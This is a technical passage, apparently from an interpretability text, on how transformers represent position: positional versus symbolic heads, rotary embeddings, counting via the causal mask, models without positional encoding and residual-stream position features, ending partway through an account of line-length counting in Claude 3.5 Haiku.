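Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, followed the scores through training. They trained a 12-layer rotary model on two tasks with the same structure, using only one head per layer to make each head's role easier to isolate. Every input has 17 tokens and takes one to four hops to solve.

- **Number task.** Each number says how many places to jump back, starting from the last token, until a jump lands on a letter. In "a b c 2 1", the 1 leads to the 2, which leads to "b".
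- **Letter task.** Each token is a pair. The second letter of a pair names the first letter of the pair to visit next, until the path reaches a letter-number pair. In "c2 a5 da ed", the last pair leads to "da", which leads to "a5".

Before training, the random weights gave nearly uniform attention, so the heads' positional and symbolic scores were both high. Accuracy peaked only when the heads had become pure, with one score high and the other low. The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones.

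In the number task, the model learned to solve one-hop inputs first, then two, three and four hops as more positional heads appeared. In the letter task, it learned all four at nearly the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to a symbolic head in the last layer, which every letter input required and which formed last.

They inspected attention on inputs that the models solved and reduced the computation to three operations. **Index** takes the number at a position, looks that many places back, and copies the token there only if it is a letter. **Retrieval** finds the earlier pair whose first letter matches and copies it. **Reflexive** leaves a token unchanged, which carries the answer up through the remaining layers.

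In "a b c 2 1", the first Index layer replaces the 2 with "b", but the final 1 copies nothing because the token before it is still a number. The second Index layer finds "b" in that position and copies it. Four hops need four such layers, and the frequencies fit this well. In the number model, the average frequency used was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers, 0.27 in the fifth, and about 0.005 in the rest. In the letter model, it was below 0.012 in every layer but the first.

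A head can solve the Reflexive task by attending to its own token either by position (Δ = 0) or by content. The trained models solved it symbolically, by content, although the task doesn't require this.

### Index and Retrieval with one rotation plane

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a single head with one rotation plane can perform either operation on texts up to any fixed length. The plane turns by θ radians per token.

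For Index, every token gets the same key v. The query for the number r is v turned back by rθ. The score is then

cos((Δ − r)θ)

which peaks r places back, whatever tokens are there. This is the one-plane previous-token head from before, with the number setting the preferred offset. The value matrix erases numbers and doubles letters, so a letter overrides the number at the query, while attending to another number changes nothing.

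For Retrieval, the letters sit at equal angles around a circle, α = 2π/(number of letters) apart. If u steps around the circle separate the key's letter from the one the query wants, the score is

cos(uα + Δθ)

A match has u = 0. The term Δθ is unwanted drift, so θ has to be small enough that a distant key isn't mistaken for the wrong letter. When θ = 0, there is no drift and the head is purely symbolic.

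A purely symbolic head can't perform Index, because swapping two letters would change the right answer but not the head's output. A purely positional head can't perform Retrieval, because it would keep attending to the same position if the matching pair moved.

In earlier one-layer experiments, Urrutia and Salas trained models with a single plane at various speeds on simpler versions of these tasks, with 32 tokens before the query. Slow planes failed at indexing, and did worst when the answer was in the middle of the text, where the right token has close competing tokens on both sides. Fast planes failed at retrieval, and did worst when the answer was at either end, because their construction sets the query to match best at the middle and a match at the ends has rotated furthest.

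### Discrepancy and longer sequences

Urrutia and colleagues define the discrepancy of a head at length n as the largest gap between its highest and second-highest score on any input of that length. If even this best case is close to zero, the head can barely pick out the right token. For their two constructions they give these bounds:

| Operation | Upper bound on discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Index | The smaller of 1 − cos θ and 2π²/n² |
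| Retrieval | 1 − cos(α − nθ) |

The first Index bound rules out planes that rotate very slowly, because they barely separate neighbouring positions. The second holds at any speed, because in a longer text some competing offset brings the plane closer to the same angle. The proof doesn't guarantee that this offset falls inside the text, so the true gap can be up to about four times the bound when the target is in the middle, but it still shrinks as 1/n².

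Suppose θ = 0.8 and the query holds the number 3, so the right token is 3 places back. In a text of 17 tokens, the best rival is 11 places back and scores 0.007 less. For the right token to get twice as much attention as this rival, the product of the query and key lengths must be about 100. In a text of 100 tokens, a rival 58 places back scores 0.00016 less, and the product must be about 4,400. Using several planes reduces the problem, as it does for a previous-token head.

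The retrieval bound stays away from zero at every length if θ = 0. For slow planes, the drift matters only in long texts.

To test the prediction, the team lengthened the inputs by adding ignorable tokens before the answer. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, about 53 times the training length, while the number model mostly failed on longer inputs. The prediction got the direction of this difference right, but the constructions underestimate the lengths the letter model can handle. With eight letters and θ = 0.0027, one of the speeds in the trained model, the retrieval bound falls to zero at about 290 tokens. The trained model must have a more robust match than a single plane provides.

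They also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial models, with instructions and examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off. Each cell shows accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task.

| Length | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.34 / 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
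| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about rotary embeddings, because the developers haven't published these models' positional schemes and counting back 100 places in one pass could be hard for many other reasons. The selection of models also favours the letter task. A model had to score at least 85% on that task at length 16 to be included, which excluded GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The number task had no such requirement.

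### How the amount of data can decide between the two

A trained model could often reduce its error with either positional or content-based attention. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when each is better in a very simple case.

Each input has two tokens, each a vector of d random numbers, and the model adds a position vector p to the first and −p to the second. A single learned vector w produces both queries and keys, so the score for a pair is proportional to (w · (xᵢ + pᵢ)) × (w · (xⱼ + pⱼ)). The model has to imitate a target whose attention mixes a fixed pattern, with 60% of each token's attention on itself and 40% on the other token, and a pattern that depends on what the tokens are.

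The researchers found two main solutions. In the positional solution, w points along p, so each token tends to match itself and mismatch the other, which imitates the fixed pattern. In the semantic solution, w points along the target's own content vector, so the attention depends on the tokens. When the fixed pattern makes up 30% of the target, the positional solution has the lower training error until the number of training examples divided by d passes a critical value, after which the semantic solution does. This critical value rises with the fixed pattern's share of the target.

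With too little data, the attention layer did worse than a table of learned weights that ignores the tokens. It beat the table only after the semantic solution became the better one.

This result describes which solution is best, but gradient descent may not find it. Cui and colleagues started training close to one solution or the other. From random starting points, training reached either one or got stuck elsewhere. The sudden switch also depends on how the target combines the two patterns. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) describes a variant that puts position inside the target's softmax, where the best solution shifts smoothly from one kind to the other. So we can't use the result to explain the pure heads in the 12-layer model, which in any case appeared during training on a fixed set of examples.

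### Two hard cases

A head that attends to the nearest matching token uses content to find the matches and position to choose between them. Suppose the text is "A1 B2 A3 C4" and the query is for A. A match adds 5 to the score, and each step of distance subtracts 1. With the query itself excluded, the attention weights on the four items are 0.12, 0.00, 0.86 and 0.02.

| Swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
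|---|---|---|
| A3 and C4 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A3 and B2 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A1 and A3 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The first two swaps look purely symbolic and the third purely positional. The head's average scores over all six possible swaps, with τ = 0.1, are 0.16 for position and 0.89 for content, so an analyst would probably call it a content head and miss its preference for the nearer copy. Looking at individual swaps would be better, especially those between tokens that match equally well.

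Urrutia and Salas prove that a simple one-head model can't solve this task if the head is purely positional or purely symbolic. Two planes are enough if one is unrotated and matches the letter, and the other rotates slowly and favours nearer copies. In their experiments, a model with one plane failed and a model with these two planes succeeded. The head adds the two planes' terms, much as an ALiBi head adds a distance penalty to its content term.

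A head that reads a number from its query and attends that many positions away counts as purely positional under the definition, because the test changes only the keys. But its attention depends entirely on that number, so no single distance curve describes it. By contrast, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that GPT-2's first-layer positional kernels depend only weakly on the current token.

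Methods that average over queries would miss this head. In the Index construction with θ = 0.87, the queries for the numbers 1 to 16 are spread around the circle, so their average is only about 9% as long as each one. The match between the average query and the average key, which Jonasson used to measure positional preference, would be almost flat. To detect the dependence, an analyst has to change the query as well, for example by replacing a 3 with a 5 and checking whether attention moves two places further back.

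## How absolute position appears when only distance is encoded

Rotary embeddings and distance biases put only the offset between two tokens into the attention score. If we number the tokens of a text from 1,001 instead of 1, every offset stays the same and so does the model's output, apart from rounding. Such a model therefore can't access a token's position number. But it can compute how many tokens came before, as can a model with no positional encoding, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

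### Counting with the causal mask

Suppose a head's score depends only on the offset, through some function f(Δ). For a query at position i, counting from 1, the attention weight on the token Δ places back is

exp f(Δ) / [exp f(0) + exp f(1) + … + exp f(i − 1)]

The softmax numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has one term for each visible token, so it grows with the query's position i. If all the scores are equal, every visible token gets a weight of 1/i. The first token's weight is then 1/2 when the query is the 2nd token, 1/10 when it is the 10th and 1/100 when it is the 100th.

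A head can write this number into the residual stream. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, give a construction that needs only one layer:

1. Every token's embedding has a 1 in one coordinate, and only the BOS token has a 1 in another.
2. W_K reads only the first of these coordinates, so all keys are identical and each visible token gets a weight of 1/i.
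3. W_V reads only the other one, so the head's output is 1/i times a fixed direction.
4. The MLP turns 1/i into i.

Later heads can provably use the stored position to build a term that depends only on distance. For example, a head reproduces ALiBi if its score rises in proportion to the key's stored position. Some of ALiBi's own implementations also compute the bias from the key's position.

The count becomes less precise later in the text. The weight on the first token falls by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3, but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. If a head relies on the denominator for the count, a strong preference for nearby tokens makes the count imprecise even sooner. With an ALiBi slope of 1/2 and equal content, the weight on the current token is 1 at position 1, 0.62 at position 2 and 0.396 at position 10. It never falls below 0.393.

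The mask affects a layer's attention weights but not its scores, which the head computes before the softmax. The mask can change the scores in later layers, because that layer's output feeds into their queries and keys.

### Models trained without positional encoding

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on an excerpt of the Pile, a large English text collection. The model without positional encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors, 12.93 for sinusoidal ones and 12.51 for ALiBi. It did slightly worse than the others in every comparison, but the gap to learned vectors was tiny.

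The team then trained small networks, called probes, to predict each token's position from its residual-stream vector. At the input, the probes did no better than chance. Within four layers they were clearly picking up position, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors. Their guesses were less accurate later in the text, as we would expect from a count based on 1/i.

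A probe shows only that positional information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, and the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that word order matters to the model, but the model might be using the order of nearby words rather than absolute position.

Haviv et al. (2022) conjectured that a causal language model without positional encoding infers position by counting the tokens it can attend to. To test this, they trained a masked language model, in which every token can attend to the whole text, so the count is the same at every position. Without positional encoding its perplexity was 147, against about 4 with learned, sinusoidal or ALiBi encodings.

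Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found a positional signal that needs no training and no BOS token. In a freshly initialized model the attention weights are nearly equal, so a head at position i outputs roughly the average of i unrelated vectors, which shrinks as i grows. With GPT's usual settings, the variance of each number in the attention output is about 0.094/i, or 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00094 at position 100. Probes could recover position from a frozen random network given random vectors as input. After training, the lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but higher layers departed from it. In a bidirectional model every token averages over the same number of vectors, so the signal disappears.

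Both signals depend on the tokens differing. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a text consists of one repeated token, a model without positional encoding gives the same output at every position, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many there are. This is also true of rotary and ALiBi models, even though their attention weights aren't uniform. With a BOS token at the start, the outputs can differ by position, and the model can count the copies.

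### How the mask changes scores in later layers

It isn't obvious how an attention head would use the size of a single vector. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings via Similarity of Nearby Embeddings*, found a more usable signal in the similarity between residual-stream vectors, which is higher for nearby positions than for distant ones. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, explain why, using a model with no learned weights.

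In their simplest case, all token vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to each other. After one attention layer, each vector contains a small share of every vector before it, so any two positions overlap. For a given query, the overlap is the same for every earlier key. But the vectors near the start are longer, since they average over fewer tokens, and normalization divides the overlap by the key's length. Earlier keys therefore score lower. Their formula gives these second-layer scores:

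| Query position | Key position | Offset Δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.070 |

The head gives nearby keys higher scores, as it would with a distance bias. But the score at offset Δ = 1 also falls from 0.106 to 0.070 between positions 10 and 20, so the scores can't be a function of offset alone. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained without positional encoding, the second-layer pattern was much stronger than in the simulation because the learned matrices amplified it.

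They then looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, which all use rotary embeddings. They averaged the attention scores over 1,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens and subtracted the mean score at each offset. If average scores depended only on distance, nothing would remain. Almost nothing remained in the first layer, but later layers showed a pattern of up to about 1 point, in scores that typically range from −10 to 10. In their simulations with rotary embeddings, the pattern disappeared when they removed the mask.

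A difference of 1 point multiplies a key's attention relative to the others by up to 2.7, so it can affect a head whose scores are close. But the pattern is strongest at the first few keys, where heads also tend to treat the opening token differently, and the averages don't separate the two effects.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports the opposite bias, towards early tokens. Early tokens gain an advantage over several layers because every later token has already taken in information from them. With two layers of uniform attention and no residual connection, the first token's vector has a weight of 29% in the 10th token's output, while the 10th token's own vector has a weight of only 1%. So even if each head slightly favours recent keys, the whole network can be more sensitive to the start of the text. A distance bias or rotary embedding counteracts this by weakening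 attention to distant tokens in each layer.

### Length generalization and dropping rotary embeddings

If a model can track position without an explicit encoding, adding one might do more harm than good on texts longer than those it trained on. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this by training 107-million-parameter models from scratch on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. In most tasks, the training problems had lengths up to 20 and the test problems up to 40. All the schemes did nearly perfectly at the training lengths. At longer lengths, the models without positional encoding ranked best on average, followed by those with T5's bias and then ALiBi, while the rotary and sinusoidal models did poorly.

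The researchers also compared attention patterns and concluded that the models without encoding had learned something like T5's relative bias. Their measure uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one matching pair per layer is enough to make two models look similar. The conclusion doesn't conflict with Haviv and colleagues' finding that absolute position can be read from the residual stream, since a model can store a position count and use it to compute distances.

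The advantage was less clear at larger scale. Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained three models of about a billion parameters each on 1,024-token code texts. The models had similar perplexity up to that length. On longer texts, the rotary model failed, while ALiBi and the model without encoding continued to perform well up to almost twice the training length. Past that point, ALiBi was more stable. Fine-tuning these models on the original tasks produced no difference between the schemes, presumably because the tasks were much shorter than the context.

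Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, which uses rotary embeddings for most of training and then removes them. They argue that the encoding mainly helps a model learn quickly. At initialization, the gradients that would teach a head to attend to the current or previous token are larger in rotary models, and the difference grows in deeper layers. Without an encoding, attention starts nearly uniform and only slowly develops a preference for particular positions.

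They trained a rotary model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, removed the rotations from every layer and continued for 2 billion more. It matched the perplexity of a model that kept its rotations for all 16 billion tokens, and it did better than one that never had any. They then tested retrieval at twice the training length, with these success rates in percent:

| Model | Values for several keys | Value for one key | All values for one key |
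|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Rotary, then removed | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

In a further test on Llama 2 7B, retraining for 20 billion tokens (about 1% of the original training) raised the average score on three long-text tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, while YaRN scored 19.1. These scores are still low, and users would probably fine-tune a rotary model on long texts before relying on it for such tasks.

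Every layer of a DroPE model is like the unrotated layers of SmolLM3. It has a single W_QK and gets position only from the residual stream, where it is mixed with other information. By Barbero and colleagues' proof about the sequence "BOS x x", a first-layer previous-token head like the one in Gemma 7B can't work after DroPE retraining. A later layer would have to attend to the previous token instead, as in GPT-2. Comparing a model's previous-token and induction heads before and after this retraining would be a good test of how much a circuit depends on the encoding.

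### The fixed computation at the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. The residual stream at that position therefore depends only on the first token's embedding in every layer. This is still true with rotary embeddings, because the offset from a token to itself is 0.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, confirmed this in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Both models place BOS before every text, and in every layer measured, the vector at that position was the same for all eight prompts. These vectors were also very long, with a length of about 593 in the middle layers of the Llama model, roughly 14 times that of a typical vector later in the text.

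An analyst can therefore compute these vectors once and treat them as part of the weights. Any head that attends to BOS copies a known vector, scaled by an attention weight that can depend on how many tokens came before. Qwen2.5-3B doesn't add BOS, so the fixed computation starts from whatever token comes first. In two heads that attend almost entirely to the first token, that token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output.

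### Measuring absolute position in rotary models

Ruscio and colleagues wanted to know how much absolute position affects attention in these rotary models, and where it comes from. They used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and did the following for each head:

1. They sampled 4,000 query-key pairs and recorded the attention scores.
2. They predicted the scores from the offset alone, with a separate free value for each offset.
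3. They added the query's position and the key's position as linear predictors.
4. They defined leakage as the extra share of the variance that step 3 explains.

The baseline already fits any function of the offset, so step 3 can detect only a steady rise or fall in the score as the query and key move through the text together.

The average leakage was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. So absolute position explains 1% to 2% of the variance in a typical head, although one Mistral head reached 24%. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave about the same leakage as real text, which suggests that the leakage doesn't come from the way documents usually begin.

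Most of the leakage occurs early in the text. The table shows leakage by query position, counting from 0, with and without the causal mask. Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask only when running the models and did not retrain them.

| Query positions | 0–4 | 5–11 | 12–24 | 25–49 | 100–199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Llama without mask | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
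| Qwen | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Qwen without mask | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Mistral | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Mistral without mask | 0.161 | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the concentration in the first 25 positions to the softmax denominator, which changes fastest when few tokens are visible. But it could also come from the first token, which is the key in 5 of the 15 possible pairs with a query in positions 0 to 4, and in about 1 of every 150 pairs with a query in positions 100 to 199. If a head scores the first token differently from all others, as many heads do, that difference will explain far more of the variance near the start than later in the sequence.

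They attribute the leakage that survives without the mask to the residual stream and the rest to the mask. The share they assign to the residual stream varies a lot with how they average:

| Share of leakage left without the mask | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over all heads | 35% | 9% | 12% |
| Query positions 0–4 only | 39% | 20% | 51% |
| Calculated per layer, then averaged | 62% | 21% | 66% |

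The paper's overall and per-layer figures are inconsistent. Each layer of a model has the same number of heads, so the overall share must lie between the lowest and highest per-layer shares. The per-layer ranges are 50% to 70% for Llama, 15% to 30% for Qwen and about 50% to 90% for Mistral, but all three overall figures fall below them. The paper concludes that Mistral's sliding-window attention lets the residual-stream part build up with depth. This conclusion relies on the per-layer figures, and it is also doubtful because Mistral's published window is 4,096 tokens, which would hide nothing in a 256-token passage.

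### What the leakage study measured

The larger problem is that the paper defines leakage on attention scores, which are computed before the softmax denominator that is supposed to cause most of it. In the first layer, the scores depend only on the token vectors and the offset, so removing the mask can't change them, and exactly 100% of the leakage should remain. The paper reports about 50% for Mistral's first layer, and its ranges for the other two models are also well below 100%.

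One explanation is that the code recorded attention weights, or their logarithms, instead of scores. The mask would then affect the first layer directly, but its part of the leakage would follow largely from the softmax arithmetic, and we would learn little from it about the QK circuit. If the numbers are scores, the mask could have acted only through what earlier layers wrote, and both parts of the leakage reached the head through the residual stream. The paper's split would then separate position information that depends on the mask from information that doesn't. I would not use the split to decide how much of a head's behaviour comes from its softmax.

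Removing the mask also changes the activations. The first token can now attend to the whole passage, so its vector is no longer the fixed one described above, and every layer after the first receives inputs unlike those in training. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two parts is an approximation. As an indirect check, they disabled the rotation in two ways, by removing it and by shuffling the frequencies among the planes. The leakage rose by similar factors in Llama (2.9 and 2.7) and Mistral (both 2.1), but the factors differed more in Qwen (3.2 and 2.4). Neither intervention changes the mask, so the comparison can't show whether the mask's part and the stream's part add up. The rise is also ambiguous because leakage is a share of the total variance, so it can go up just because the scores vary less with distance.

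The experiments on the first token's vector have the same limitation, because Ruscio and colleagues ran them without the mask. In Llama-3.2-3B, they replaced the BOS embedding with that of a random token, and leakage for the first five queries fell from 0.115 to 0.068. They base on this their claim that the BOS embedding accounts for 40% of the residual-stream part at early queries. The drop is about 16% of the leakage with the mask (0.288). Replacing the first token's vector at a single middle layer reduced leakage by 22%, but replacing it at every layer increased it by 28%. They suggest that the last intervention added variation between prompts at a position where there is normally none. The BOS embedding has some effect, but the experiments don't show how large it is.

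They also tried to find and remove the position information in Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting the residual-stream direction that best predicted position lowered the average leakage by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the first token lowered it by 8%, and switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. They conclude that the information is spread over many heads and directions. That is plausible, but deleting one direction at one layer is a weak test. Later layers can write the information again, and a model may need several directions to represent position, as in GPT-2, where the helix alone takes up three.

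## Position features in the residual stream

Absolute position information enters at the input in models such as GPT-2 and comes from the causal mask in rotary models. In both cases it is mixed with other information in the residual stream, and analysts usually look for it with probes, averaged activations or dictionary learning.

### Probes, averages and dictionaries

A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. It predicts a number, such as a token's position, from a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, plus a constant. Researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in position that the prediction accounts for.

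A linear probe's R² is a poor guide to the shape of the representation. If the vectors for 150 positions lie evenly along half a circle, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.986, almost as high as if they lay on a straight line. If they lie evenly around a full circle, R² falls to 0.61, even though every position still has its own vector. A classification probe avoids this problem because it learns a separate direction for each position and picks the best match.

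Averaging can estimate position features without training. If we average the residual stream vectors at position 50 over thousands of texts, most of the differences between the texts cancel out, leaving the part that is present at position 50 regardless of the text.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind QK attribution, learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each vector as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

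where b is a constant vector and the activations f are never negative. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and large activations, so only a few activations are above zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature, and analysts work out its meaning by checking which tokens activate it. Unlike a probe, a dictionary doesn't require them to decide in advance what to look for.

### Splitting vectors into position and context

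Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied averaging to every layer of several models. They split the vector at position t of text c into four parts:

x = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The position part, pos_t, is the average at position t across texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in one text, minus μ. It mostly reflects the text's topic. The residual contains everything else, including much of the information about which token is at that position.

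In GPT-2, the positional components of the residual stream form a smooth spiral in about a dozen dimensions until the last few layers, where the structure can collapse. After the first layer, these position vectors are about 11 times longer than before it and nearly orthogonal to their starting values, so the spiral isn't simply left over from the input.

Song and Zhong also prove that smoothness is enough to produce this kind of shape. If the similarity between two position vectors changes smoothly with their positions, a few slow cosine waves can approximate all the similarities. A spiral is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. However, the shape depends on the training data. The ten slowest waves accounted for over 99% of the pattern in GPT-2, but about 50% in a small model trained only on addition problems.

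The position part is much smaller in models that don't add position vectors. The table gives averages over layers on web text. The size column compares the position parts with the full vectors (after subtracting μ), each measured along its own strongest direction.

| Model | Scheme | Relative size of position part | Cosine similarity of position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 0.84 | 0.05 |
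| BERT | Learned vectors | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM (560 million parameters) | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly orthogonal, but only in GPT-2 and BERT is the similarity between them below 0.1, which is roughly the paper's figure for random vectors. In Llama 2 it reaches 0.32 on Wikipedia text. The spiral is also a minor part of the position components obtained by averaging in Llama 2. In layers 1 to 11, a single direction accounts for at least 95% of their total squared length. In GPT-2, the strongest direction accounts for about half, as it would for a circle. A few positions with extremely long vectors could explain Llama 2's result, although Song and Zhong left out the first token.

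Because the position and context parts can overlap, deleting the directions that the position parts occupy can also erase differences between texts. This happens if the context parts lie partly along those directions. Subtracting pos_t avoids the problem because it removes the same vector from every text.

With this split, the four-term expansion of GPT-2's first-layer scores applies to every layer. Song and Zhong found that the position-position term dominates in one head that attends to neighbouring tokens. In heads that attend to identical tokens, or to the token an induction head would copy, the dominant term contains no position part. Many of GPT-2's QK matrices have a matching structure, consisting mostly of a small block that acts on the 20 or so strongest position directions, plus a diagonal that strengthens or weakens everything else.

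### Positional vectors in models with other schemes

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same averages in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* to see how positional information spreads through a model. They continued training several versions of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens, including one with rotary embeddings, one with ALiBi and one with no positional encoding.

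After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had position vectors that differed clearly from the rest. By the seventh layer, all position vectors were distinct. In a version without positional encoding, where heads could attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of distinct position vectors grew by about 512 with each layer. We would expect this if positional information starts at the beginning of the text and moves forward one window per layer.

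To test this, Dong and colleagues deleted parts of the first four tokens' vectors in the attention layers, then compared the position vectors of tokens after the 256th with the originals.

| Deleted from the first four tokens | Similarity, no encoding | Perplexity, no encoding | Similarity, rotary | Perplexity, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| The whole value vector | −0.16 | over 1,000 | 0.84 | 11.98 |
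| The average vector at each position | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| Only the part of that average that varies with position | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| Everything except the average | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |

Deleting positional information from tokens 4 to 256 instead had little effect, with similarities of at least 0.90. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors for all later positions.

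The rotary result is odd because deleting part of the average vector did far more damage than deleting all of it. The partial deletion leaves the first tokens with the vector of a typical position, so later heads may treat them as ordinary tokens. Most heads also attend heavily to the first token, so changing it disrupts much more than position information. The deletions show that the model needs these vectors, but not that position is the reason.

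A second experiment gives more specific evidence. The version without encoding broke down on texts longer than its 2,048-token training length, with a perplexity above 1,000 on books at 4,096 tokens. Dong and colleagues then replaced the position vectors in one early layer with a stretched copy of those from the training range, so that position 4,000 looked roughly like position 2,000. Perplexity fell to 15.58. The replacement changed only the average vector at each position, so the model's predictions depend on that vector.

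### Position features in a GPT-2 dictionary

Dictionary features are unusually easy to study at the input to GPT-2's first layer, because every possible vector there is the sum of one token embedding and one position vector. One dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features and was trained on texts of 128 tokens. To find its positional features, we can average each feature's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position and look for high peaks. Only about 50 features have them. Each is active over a short range of positions, so a plot of its activation against position looks like a bump.

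The bumps are partly a product of the method. Suppose the positions lie on a circle and a dictionary has eight directions, 45 degrees apart. A position at 20 degrees is 0.60 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.48 times the direction at 45 degrees. Descriptions such as "active around position 40" are correct for each feature, but a list of them leaves out the circle. Neighbouring positions also have very similar vectors, and the penalty on activations discourages separate features for them, which is probably why there are fewer features than positions.

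The dictionary also becomes inaccurate beyond position 128. Its positional features respond as if late tokens were much earlier in the text, and its token features become unreliable. For instance, a feature for arrows such as "->" is active on the word fragment "leep" late in a text. The reconstruction error is larger than for a random vector of similar length. Dictionaries for the rotary Pythia models don't seem to have this problem.

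Position still affects feature activations in dictionaries for GPT-2's later layers. The average activation across all features rises and falls about twice over the 1,024 positions in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3. Shuffling or zeroing the position vectors removes the pattern. A dictionary's features depend more on its training texts than on the random seed. Between 55% and 85% of features recur when only the seed changes, and fewer recur when the texts change. These figures cover all features, so they don't show whether positional features are more stable than others.

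The input to a rotary model's first layer contains no position information, so a dictionary trained there cannot find position features. The residual stream at later layers can contain position information, including kinds that no encoding scheme provides.

### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens as input. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first put online by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line reaches 42 characters with the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. When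 the next word is "tin", which fits, the model predicts "tin".

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked in the residual stream for the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, but as the half-circle example suggests, a linear probe can succeed even when the count doesn't lie along a straight line. When they averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with six directions accounting for 95% of the variation. Song and Zhong used the same averaging method with token position instead of character count.

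A dictionary first revealed the character count. The dictionary contains ten features that are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Dictionaries of different sizes produced nearly the same ranges, so this division of the curve isn't arbitrary. Some features split further, for example into versions that are more active on long lines.

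The model's computation has four parts:

1. **Counting.** Several heads in the first two layers estimate how far the line has progressed. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last line break, and then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose a head switches after 5 tokens and can then look back 10. While it attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of about 20 characters, because tokens average about 4 characters. Once the line break is out of its range, it writes about 60. It also corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of five such heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads reach 0.97.
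2. **Storing the line width.** Each line-break token holds the length of the line it ended, on a similar curve.
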